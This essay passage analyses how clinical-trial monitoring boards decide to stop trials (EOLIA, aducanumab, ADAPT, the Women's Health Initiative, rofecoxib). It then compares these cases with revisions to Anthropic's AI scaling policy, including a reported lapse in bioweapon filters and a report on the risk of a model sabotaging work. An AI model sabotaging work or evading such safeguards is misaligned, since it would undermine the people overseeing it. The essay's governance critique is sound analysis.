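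Combes, Peek and colleagues (2020), in *ECMO for severe ARDS*, combined the individual records of 429 patients from EOLIA and CESAR, an earlier British trial, and also found lower mortality with ECMO. After 90 days, 36% of the patients assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 48% of the others (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.94). CESAR is imperfect evidence for ECMO because the investigators sent the ECMO group to a single specialist hospital, and about a quarter of that group never received ECMO. Better general care at the hospital could explain part of the difference.

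Stopping EOLIA early probably lost less information than you might expect from the debate over it. Another 82 patients would have narrowed the confidence interval by only about 13%, and at the trial's recruitment rate, enrolling them would have taken nearly two more years.

### The case for the two boards

Both boards can say they followed rules everyone had agreed to before the results were known. A change of dose halfway through is the kind of reason a hopeful company would give for continuing. If the aducanumab board had accepted it and both trials had then failed, critics would have asked why the board ignored a clear rule.

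The board also had reason to doubt that the drug worked, because many earlier treatments aimed at amyloid had failed, including several antibodies. That history made it easier to believe that EMERGE's good result was luck and that the pooled effect, close to zero, was about right. Despite their criticisms, Gallo and Roychoudhury declined to pass final judgment on the decision because they did not know everything the board had seen.

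Continuing a trial exposes the people in it to further risk. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of patients on high-dose aducanumab, compared with 3% on placebo. Most had no symptoms, but a few had seizures or other serious effects. In EOLIA, 46% of the ECMO group had bleeding that required a transfusion, compared with 28% of the ventilator group. Gallo and Roychoudhury argue that a trial with no futility rule would be hard to defend, since patients would face such risks however poor the results became.

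For aducanumab, though, the downside of waiting was limited. Recruitment had ended in July 2018, so continuing would have exposed no new patients, and the last of those already enrolled would have finished treatment around the start of 2020. The board could have asked for another analysis within a few months, using the data that had come in since December. This would have been consistent with the agreed plan, which allowed the board to look beyond the 20% threshold. From what is publicly known, I think another analysis would have been the better choice.

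The EOLIA board had less reason to depart from its rule. No assumption had visibly failed, and the planners had known that doctors might use ECMO as a rescue treatment. To continue, the board would have had to decide that a 10-point reduction in deaths was worth detecting, although the investigators had designed the trial to detect a 20-point reduction. The time to make that judgment about the trial's purpose was before the first patient joined.

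## Decisions that no boundary covered: ADAPT, the Women's Health Initiative and rofecoxib

In December 2004 the investigators running ADAPT, a trial of two painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, stopped giving both drugs because another trial had just found that one of them, celecoxib, seemed to cause heart attacks and strokes. Nothing in ADAPT's own results required a halt, and a week earlier its monitoring board had recommended continuing. In February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had ended the Women's Health Initiative's trial of oestrogen, although the monitoring board was split and no result had reached its boundary. A warning sign about rofecoxib, a painkiller related to celecoxib, appeared in the VIGOR trial in 2000, but its meaning was unclear and the drug stayed on sale until 2004.

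### Outside evidence in the ADAPT trial

ADAPT compared celecoxib, naproxen (an older painkiller sold over the counter) and a placebo. Its 2,528 volunteers were at least 70 years old and had a close relative with dementia but did not have it themselves. The National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, sponsored the trial. The monitoring board had four independent voting members and three non-voting members from the trial, including the institute's project officer. The board advised the institute and the steering committee, the investigators in charge of the trial.

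ADAPT was in difficulty before the celecoxib news. Merck had withdrawn rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, and participants who knew that celecoxib was a similar drug became nervous. *Painkiller trial halted over heart fears* (Marris, 2004) quotes John Breitner, who led the trial, as saying that his team was having "a devil of a time keeping people on the medicine". The board met on 10 December, judged the risks of naproxen minor and recommended that the trial continue.

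On Friday 17 December the National Cancer Institute suspended celecoxib in a trial to prevent colorectal cancer. That trial's board had found 2.5 times the risk of major cardiovascular events, according to NIH (2004). ADAPT's steering committee consulted the chair of its own board and staff at the National Institute on Aging, then voted the same day to suspend celecoxib and naproxen. Breitner's team spent the weekend telephoning participants to tell them to stop taking their pills.

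The case for suspending celecoxib was strong. The cancer trial later reported a hazard ratio of 2.3 for the group taking the same dose as in ADAPT. In ADAPT, 5.7% of people on placebo had a cardiovascular event or a minor stroke within three years. A hazard ratio of 2.3 would raise this to nearly 13%, in healthy people who might never have developed Alzheimer's disease and had no other reason to take the drug.

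ADAPT's own data pointed to a different conclusion. The table gives the results from the ADAPT Research Group's *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (2006) and the narrower count from a commentary published alongside it.

| | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with follow-up | 717 | 713 | 1,070 |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 17 | 23 | 22 |
| The same, plus heart failure and minor stroke | 28 | 40 | 37 |
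| Hazard ratio for the wider count (95% confidence interval) | 1.10 (0.67 to 1.79) | 1.63 (1.04 to 2.55) | – |

Celecoxib, the drug that had caused the alarm, appeared to add little risk and naproxen appeared to add more, but neither result was firm. The confidence interval for celecoxib included a 79% increase in risk. The naproxen result reached conventional significance only on the wider count. The investigators had also chosen these combined outcomes after the trial stopped, partly to match those used in the cancer trial.

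### The dispute over naproxen

On 20 December NIH held a press conference and issued a release, *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Suspended in Large Alzheimer's Disease Prevention Trial* (2004). NIH attributed the suspension partly to the findings on celecoxib, but added that ADAPT's data indicated "an apparent increase" in heart and stroke events on naproxen. Newspapers reported the naproxen risk on their front pages, and worried patients called their doctors.

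The cardiologist Steven Nissen attacked both the suspension and the warning. He argued in *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006), the commentary published with the results, that NIH officials had looked at the data outside any scheduled review, seen a marginal difference and stopped the trial themselves. He wrote that an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have prevented the stop, and that the steering committee should have refused to let officials see the results early.

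The investigators Breitner, Martin and Meinert (2006) disputed Nissen's account in *The Suspension of Treatments in ADAPT*, writing that the steering committee, not NIH, was responsible for the decision. By their timeline, the NIH director's office reviewed the cardiovascular results on 20 December, three days after the suspension. This weakens Nissen's claim that officials stopped the trial, but not his criticism of the public warning.

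They also rejected his use of stopping rules, arguing that investigators collect safety data to protect participants and usually apply formal rules to prevent premature claims of benefit, not of harm. Nissen was nevertheless right about the statistics. The published naproxen result corresponds to a Z-value of about 2.1, which would not cross an O'Brien-Fleming boundary at any interim look in a five-look trial. Trials can have looser boundaries for harm, as the Women's Health Initiative did, but even its loosest boundary for a single disease would have required a Z of about 3.2 a third of the way through. ADAPT had probably not got that far, since it planned up to seven years of follow-up and the median so far was under two.

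But the investigators had never claimed that the naproxen data justified stopping, and the reasons they gave were practical. To continue with naproxen alone, they would have needed new consent forms, reviews by seven ethics committees and renewed consent from every participant. Continuing would also have implied that naproxen was safer than celecoxib, which their own data did not suggest. One of them, Constantine Lyketsos, told an FDA hearing that the issue was "more of practicalities than of our internal data", according to BioSpace's *The Naproxen Risk That Wasn't*. On 23 December the FDA put a hold on prevention trials that used celecoxib, which would have interrupted all of ADAPT's treatments for months anyway.

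These reasons justify suspending naproxen much better than they justify warning the public about it. A steering committee can reasonably stop giving an unproven preventive drug because the trial has become unworkable. But when an announcement pairs the suspension with a statistic, readers may conclude that the statistic caused it. NIH (2006) later acknowledged that the naproxen data "were not considered sufficient in themselves" to interrupt treatment.

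In February 2005, FDA's advisers recommended leaving naproxen out of any heart warnings for painkillers of its type, Pink Sheet reported. FDA, however, concluded that a higher cardiovascular risk might be common to the whole class. Nissen cited a 2006 analysis of 23 studies that put naproxen's relative risk at 0.97, but most evidence of that kind came from observational studies rather than randomised comparisons with placebo.

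Breitner and colleagues offered a "mother test" of whether, knowing what they now knew, they would advise an ageing mother to keep taking the drugs in ADAPT. None of the trial's leaders could say yes. The test is a good check on whether investigators are asking volunteers to accept something they would not accept for their own families. It is less useful for deciding when to stop, because publicity alone can change the answer. It also leaves out the people who might benefit from the trial's result. ADAPT ended its treatments without establishing whether either drug delays Alzheimer's disease. Five journals rejected its safety results, usually for not being definitive, before another published them.

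### A global index for competing risks

The Women's Health Initiative had planned for harm in far more detail. It ran two large trials of hormone treatment after the menopause, sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), another part of NIH. One tested oestrogen plus progestin in women with a uterus, and the other tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. Both were designed mainly to test whether hormones prevent coronary heart disease, and the main safety concern was breast cancer.

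A hormone might prevent some diseases and cause others, so the planners needed to know how board members would weigh a mixed result. They gave the members imaginary interim results and asked whether each would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the answers shaped the monitoring plan. It is an insiders' account, written by statisticians and NHLBI staff who had seen the real interim results.

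The plan's summary measure was a global index, which recorded the first serious event each woman had. In the oestrogen-alone trial, the seven events included were coronary heart disease, stroke, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), breast cancer, colorectal cancer, hip fracture and death from any other cause. A woman who broke her hip in her second year and had a stroke in her fifth counted once, in her second year. The statisticians compared how quickly these first events accumulated on oestrogen and on placebo.

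The board could consider stopping for harm only if the result for one disease crossed its own harm boundary and the global index had a Z below −1.0, with negative values meaning that the hormone group was doing worse. It could consider stopping for benefit only if there was a convincing reduction in heart disease and the index was favourable. The index therefore kept a bad result for one disease from ending a trial in which the hormone was preventing as much serious illness as it caused.

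The planners first proposed weighting the diseases by how much suffering they cause, but could not agree on suitable weights. They instead gave every event equal weight, so a hip fracture counted as much as a stroke or a death. They fixed the list in advance so that nobody could later add or drop a disease to make the hormones look better.

The combined trial followed the plan closely. In spring 2002 the breast cancer result reached a Z of −3.19, past its boundary of −2.32, and the index was also past its limit, at −1.62. The statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data, found both results still past their limits, and took them to the board at the end of May. The board recommended stopping, and NHLBI's director accepted the recommendation.

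The trial's planners expected hormones to act slowly, so their statistics gave little weight to early events. A heart attack in the first month counted for almost nothing, while one after three years counted fully. In 1998 another trial, HERS, reported more heart disease in the first year of hormone treatment. Because the original statistics could hide this kind of early harm, the board then asked for a second set that counted all events equally.

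The board declined to go further and redefine which outcomes it monitored. Anderson and colleagues explain that the trial's own interim results were the main reason for considering that change, so making it would have increased the risk of a false positive. The board also used its discretion to act without stopping the trials. In 2000 and again in 2001, with no disease boundary crossed, it recommended telling participants in both trials about the early risk of heart attacks, strokes and blood clots.

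### Stopping the oestrogen-alone trial

After the combined trial ended, the board recommended continuing the oestrogen-alone trial. The next dispute was over data up to 31 August 2003, at the thirteenth of 15 planned interim analyses. The Z-values in the table come from the original statistics, which give less weight to early events.

| Outcome | Oestrogen (5,310 women) | Placebo (5,429 women) | Hazard ratio | Z | Harm boundary |
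|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 166 | 169 | 1.01 | 0.39 | −2.79 |
| Stroke | 144 | 106 | 1.41 | −2.54 | −2.79 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 40 | 29 | 1.42 | −1.23 | −2.79 |
| Breast cancer | 87 | 118 | 0.75 | 1.87 | −2.03 |
| Colorectal cancer | 57 | 55 | 1.07 | −0.80 | −2.79 |
| Hip fracture | 29 | 57 | 0.52 | 2.74 | −2.79 |
| Death from other causes | 170 | 161 | 1.09 | −0.67 | −2.79 |
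| Global index | 623 | 623 | 1.02 | −0.22 | −1.00 |

The stroke result was close to its boundary but had not crossed it. The global index was far from its limit, because 28 fewer hip fractures and 31 fewer breast cancers offset the 38 extra strokes on oestrogen. The board discussed the results in November and December but could not agree. Some members wanted the women to stop their pills, while others would have let them continue if they received a clear letter about the stroke risk.

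NHLBI convened a separate committee to review the results, and on 2 February 2004 NIH decided to end treatment about a year early. NHLBI's *NIH Asks Participants in Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study* (2004) disclosed that the board had been split and gave NIH's reasons. Oestrogen had not affected heart disease, the trial's main question, and NIH considered an increased risk of stroke unacceptable in healthy volunteers, especially without a benefit to the heart. NIH also thought that the results were unlikely to change by 2005 and that it already had enough data to judge the overall risks and benefits.

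The forecast for heart disease was sound. By a rough calculation from the plan's boundaries, the trial had about 81% of its intended information. Even if oestrogen had prevented heart disease from then on as well as the planners had hoped, the chance of a convincing benefit by the end was well under 1%.

The combined trial also strengthened the evidence on stroke. The hazard ratio for stroke had been 1.41 there too, with a Z of −2.33, and combining the results of the two trials gives a Z of about −3.4. This is not a formal test, because the hormones were not identical, but it was a good reason to doubt that chance explained the strokes.

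The plan would probably never have called for a stop, even if the trial had run to its planned end. If the trends had continued, the stroke result would have had about a three in four chance of being past its boundary by then, but the global index would have had only about a 4% chance of meeting its condition. NIH replaced the plan's balance of harms and benefits with the principle that a trial should not keep exposing healthy volunteers to extra strokes once its main hoped-for benefit has gone.

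This is also the best objection to the decision. The planners had asked board members in advance how they would treat a mixture of benefits and harms, and adopted the index to stop anyone from reacting to a single disease. Some members were still willing to continue on that basis in 2003. The breast cancer result was unexpected and unsettled, and another year of treatment might have clarified it. Participants could have decided for themselves after reading the letter. The extra risk was about 12 strokes a year for every 10,000 women taking oestrogen.

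The case for NIH's principle is stronger because the index weights all events equally. The events in the table total 693 on oestrogen and 695 on placebo. If strokes count double, the totals become 837 and 801, and oestrogen looks harmful. Many people would consider a disabling stroke worse than a hip fracture, though perhaps not worse than breast cancer. A companion study of older participants also showed an early sign of more dementia and milder cognitive problems on oestrogen, neither of which the index included.

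The increase in strokes persisted in the complete results from the treatment period (hazard ratio 1.35, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.70), according to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*. Other findings came too late to count for or against the decision. *Updates in Hormone Replacement Therapy for Survivors of Gynecologic Cancers* describes long-term follow-up, presented in 2024, that linked oestrogen alone to more ovarian cancer. The index did not list ovarian cancer separately. Researchers have also proposed that the risks of hormones differ for women who start them near the menopause, whereas most of the women in the trial were over 60 when they joined.

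### Rofecoxib and the missing placebo group

VIGOR, a trial run by Merck, tested whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach and gut than naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that serious damage was about half as common on rofecoxib. But heart attacks were more common, at 0.5% on rofecoxib (roughly 20 heart attacks) and 0.1% on naproxen (roughly 4).

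Chance is a poor explanation for that gap. If the drugs carried the same risk, a split of 24 heart attacks at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur less than 0.2% of the time. It was harder to tell which drug was responsible. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them by making blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. VIGOR could not distinguish these explanations because it had no placebo group. Its investigators favoured the second, which was also better for Merck.

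When a trial compares two active drugs and one group does worse, the monitoring board cannot tell from the comparison alone whether one drug caused harm or the other protected against it. A boundary for heart attacks could have shown that the rofecoxib and naproxen groups differed, but not whether rofecoxib patients were worse off than they would have been with no drug. The cause mattered less to the board's decision, because rofecoxib patients had a higher risk of heart attack than naproxen patients under either explanation, and the board had to weigh that excess against the stomach bleeding that rofecoxib prevented. It mattered a great deal to people outside the trial, who were choosing between rofecoxib and other painkillers or none.

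To account for the whole fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Because the numbers were small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, roughly 1.7 to 15, but even at the lower end naproxen would have had to prevent about 40%. Anyone with VIGOR's figures could have made this calculation in 2000. It showed that it was unsafe to keep treating patients on the assumption that naproxen explained the difference, though it did not prove that rofecoxib was dangerous.

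Instead of stopping a trial in such a case, boards and sponsors can tell participants about the risk, exclude people with heart disease, or change the dose. VIGOR did not allow low-dose aspirin, which many people at risk of a heart attack take for protection, but a similar trial of celecoxib did. A sponsor can also start a trial with a placebo group and count heart attacks as a main outcome from the beginning.

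Merck submitted VIGOR's results to FDA in June 2000. Outside researchers raised concerns in 2001, and a 2002 analysis that included unpublished FDA data on VIGOR found a significant increase in serious clotting events among patients taking rofecoxib, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The drug's label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

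APPROVe, a trial of rofecoxib for preventing colon polyps, had a placebo group, unlike VIGOR, and showed that the drug raised the risk of clotting events. They were 1.92 times as common on rofecoxib as on placebo. The trial's board recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The ratio falls within VIGOR's wide confidence interval, but the larger gap in VIGOR may still have been partly due to chance, a higher dose or some protection from naproxen.

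More than 80 million people took rofecoxib between 1999 and 2004. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* estimates that it might have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes. This estimate, which nobody had in 2000, applies APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to everyone who used the drug. The true number was probably much lower, because many users took the drug for less time than APPROVe's patients did.

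### Conflicts of interest and the sponsor's last word

Discretion lets people act on a danger that no boundary covered, but it also lets their interests affect the decision. The ADAPT investigators argued that they, not the board, should have final responsibility, because they answer to ethics committees for participants' safety. Yet until January 2005, when he gave his share to a charity, Breitner held part of the royalty rights in two patents on using this class of painkillers to prevent Alzheimer's disease. At least four members of the steering committee also disclosed payments or support from Pfizer, which made celecoxib.

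The decision to suspend both drugs went against these interests, so they are unlikely to have caused it. If the committee had voted to continue, its reasons might have been just as honest, but outsiders could not have told a sincere belief that the risk was small from a hope that the drugs would succeed. A clear boundary, even a poor one, at least gives outsiders something to compare such a decision with.

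The FDA's advisers faced this problem in February 2005. They agreed that rofecoxib and two related drugs increased cardiovascular risk, then voted on whether to allow each one on the market. The vote for rofecoxib was 17 to 15 in favour, so one changed vote would have made a tie. The French drug bulletin Prescrire called the committees biased, citing a New York Times inquiry that concerned 10 of the 32 members. These advisers were not monitoring a trial, but one member can change the outcome of a vote this close on any panel that relies on judgment.

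A sponsor can close a trial even when every committee disagrees. WISDOM, a British trial of hormone treatment, was still running when the combined trial in the Women's Health Initiative stopped. Its investigators asked to continue, and both the steering committee and the monitoring board supported them. The Medical Research Council, which funded the trial, closed it in October 2002 after reviewing the outside results, according to *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*. Staff left for other jobs before the data were ready to analyse, and the main papers were long delayed.

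A public funder has no drug to sell, so when it stops a trial over safety it usually gives up a result it has paid for. A company may lose its product if it stops and may profit from the delay if it continues. When the evidence points to harm, a company's power to overrule a board is therefore more worrying than a public funder's. Public bodies also face pressure. NIH's director said that ADAPT would not normally have warranted a press briefing, and that intense public attention to painkillers had made an explanation necessary.

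### Containing the board's discretion

FDA's 2024 draft guidance would exclude from a board anyone with a stake in the trial, strong views on the treatment, or a continuing financial relationship with a direct competitor of the sponsor. The board's charter should explain how to handle a member who also sits on the board of a trial of a related or competing product.

The charter should also list who may attend closed sessions, who can see the results by treatment group, how many members make a quorum and when the board can hold an extra meeting. Extra meetings matter because outside evidence seldom arrives when a regular meeting is due. ADAPT's board met twice a year, and the news about celecoxib came a week after one of its meetings. The steering committee consulted only the board's chair before it voted. A charter that provided for an emergency meeting would have let the four voting members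 give an opinion on naproxen, for which there was no comparable warning from outside the trial.

These safeguards are hardest to apply when a decision mixes outside evidence with the trial's own results. FDA recommends that the sponsor or steering committee, which should not know the interim comparison, propose any protocol change in response to outside data. But only the board can tell whether the outside danger is also appearing in the trial. FDA therefore lets the board recommend stopping a treatment, changing the dose or informing participants, and leaves redesign to people who have not seen the results.

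ADAPT did not keep these roles separate. The steering committee explained its decision on naproxen partly by what the trial's data did and did not support, so it evidently knew something of the comparison. The sponsoring institute's project officer was a non-voting member of the board, and in the Women's Health Initiative some NHLBI staff also saw the unblinded results. Nissen thought this access tempted officials to interfere. It can also speed up a response to harm, as it did in the Women's Health Initiative in spring 2002, when the statisticians and the NHLBI project officer prepared for a possible stop weeks before the board met.

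Some boards act on outside evidence without this confusion. In a Japanese trial of lansoprazole for preventing stomach ulcers, the board had planned an interim analysis with stopping criteria. It instead recommended ending the trial because a companion trial had shown that the drug worked well, according to *Lansoprazole for secondary prevention of gastric or duodenal ulcers*. It was clear where the evidence came from and who had made the recommendation. The investigators then offered patients the drug openly for up to six months.

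Confidentiality protects a running trial, but it also means that only the people who made a decision can judge it at the time. FDA recommends that even the sponsor receive only as much interim data as it needs to decide on the board's recommendation. When NIH ended the oestrogen-alone trial, it announced the board's disagreement and its own reasons together, and the full results followed within months. The ADAPT investigators took almost two years to publish their results, and in the meantime the public had a warning about naproxen without the figures behind it.

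## Anthropic's scaling policy: from a promised pause to published judgment

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Since then it has published assessments of its models' risks, and its chief executive and one other officer decide whether to go ahead. This is similar to a trial sponsor dropping its stopping boundary, keeping the final decision and undertaking to publish its reasons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

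### The promise and its exception

Anthropic named its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, where scaling means training larger and more capable models. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model reached the third level if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Three revisions later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable.

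The first version also committed Anthropic to testing its models at least every three months, and whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that a model cleared in one round could not become dangerous before the next.

This looked like a schedule of interim analyses, and Anthropic had trouble keeping to it. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists the first year's lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, a minor lapse. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and so could have made the model look less capable than it was. In one area, the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of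 these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

In October 2024 the second version of the policy made the response to a test result less automatic. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A model able to copy itself and keep itself running would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards under the first version, but under the second it prompted only more testing and faster preparation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made these changes because the most accurate tests changed too often for its directors to approve them beforehand, and because it no longer thought that this degree of autonomy called for the stricter safeguards.

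Anthropic widened the escape clause at the same time. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any developer, including a commercial rival, had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. To use the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

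| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception; arguments replace tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
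| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause alone withdrawn; risk reports, roadmap and industry recommendations introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Threshold for automated research redefined; Anthropic's freedom to pause spelled out |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside review and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons redefined |
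| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research redefined again; redactions must be disclosed |

### Tests that showed neither low risk nor high

The rule faced its main test in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and applied the third-level safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of the policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test of knowledge does not show that a model could help a novice through months of laboratory work, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was high either.

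Anthropic supported a larger trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. It added that by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. A clinical trial's monitoring board can wait for more patients when a result is unclear, because the drug stays the same, but an AI developer that waits for more data may have already replaced the model it was studying.

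Anthropic treated the doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards, because the second version of its policy required it to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Trial boards follow much the same principle when they ask for less proof of harm than of benefit. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic said that the policy had pushed it to develop them and that the cost was reasonable.

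Caution was probably easier because installing filters in response to ambiguous evidence is a modest sacrifice. Stopping training for months on the same evidence could push a company out of the group of leading developers. Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted commitments of this kind in his Carnegie Endowment primer and later joined Anthropic, described pressure not to declare a threshold crossed. The rule's design creates this pressure. If crossing a threshold has severe consequences for the company and the evidence is ambiguous, everyone who interprets the evidence has a reason to find that the model falls short. They can do so without being dishonest, because ambiguous evidence always leaves a respectable argument for the convenient reading.

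A company can also relieve the pressure by changing what the threshold requires. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 with the new safeguards, and narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. The earlier standard did not require Anthropic to show that it could stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from stealing the model. The revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

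Anthropic's defence in the change log is reasonable as far as it goes. At this level, it was worried about many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if they found a way around the filters than if one of a few employees stole it. But the timing resembles Veru's late cut to the size of its sabizabulin trial, which made the next boundary easier to cross. Veru could at least say that it had not seen the results by treatment group. Anthropic runs its own tests and almost certainly knew, a week before the release, that Opus 4 might need the standard. Even if the change was right, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made it for a model a year away from release.

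A formal requirement also did not guarantee that the safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, although the policy was supposed to secure that protection. The public learned of the gap from the risk report of August 2026, a kind of document that did not exist under the old policy.

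Like the biology threshold, the threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher became hard to apply. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out now took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that the decision would not rest on those judgments alone. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

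### Reports and goals in place of the pause

The third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends safeguards for four kinds of dangerous ability, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For example, it recommends that developers protect models that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would mean withstanding well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those of May 2025 to a wider range of uses.

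Anthropic also sets itself public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after the first roadmap, Anthropic had completed two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how its data-retention rules affected its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. That was a sensible correction, since launching a project is much easier than getting a result from it.

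Anthropic's policy now relies mainly on risk reports, where it once relied on a promise to pause. Every three to six months, the company must describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, they also need approval from the company's directors and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

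Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

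Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

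Neither applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, or if Anthropic cannot find out how good a rival's safeguards are. In either case, Anthropic has no obligation to stop, however dangerous its own model may be. Both situations are quite likely among companies that keep their best models secret. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current wording says the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A monitoring board has the same freedom when no boundary has been crossed, but unlike Anthropic, it does not own the product it is judging.

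### Whether Anthropic was right to withdraw the promise

Anthropic's best argument is that if a careful AI developer paused, its rivals would continue, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its chance to study the most advanced models and to influence how others behave. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Clinical trials don't have this problem, because when a sponsor stops a trial, no less careful company gives the same patients the same drug.

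Anthropic also argued that the old policy was heading towards demands that no company could meet alone. RAND's fifth security level is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it preferred to rewrite the policy openly because a loose definition would have kept the promise only in name. Karnofsky's point about pressure strengthens this argument, because people who expect a rule to be ruinous if applied honestly may make dishonest assessments long before the rule leads to a pause.

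Critics reply that the promise mattered because keeping it might hurt the company. People had relied on it when making important decisions about the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had required a sacrifice of this size. Anyone weighing a new commitment from Anthropic now has to allow for the chance that the company will withdraw that one too. Under version 3.4, the company's directors can still change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish the new text until the day it takes effect.

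In the same announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it had recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. But a promise to pause until safeguards are ready constrains a company most when it cannot put them in place, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that situation approached.

A further objection is that the new policy leaves room for motivated reasoning. It calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but people who have spent years building a model and own shares in the company selling it are badly placed to judge the strength of their own argument. Karnofsky's observation also supports this objection. If these people felt pressure to misread a threshold, they will feel it when they assess an argument, and an argument has no fixed point that they could see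 they had passed. Wittes valued stopping boundaries for this reason, even though she used them as guidelines.

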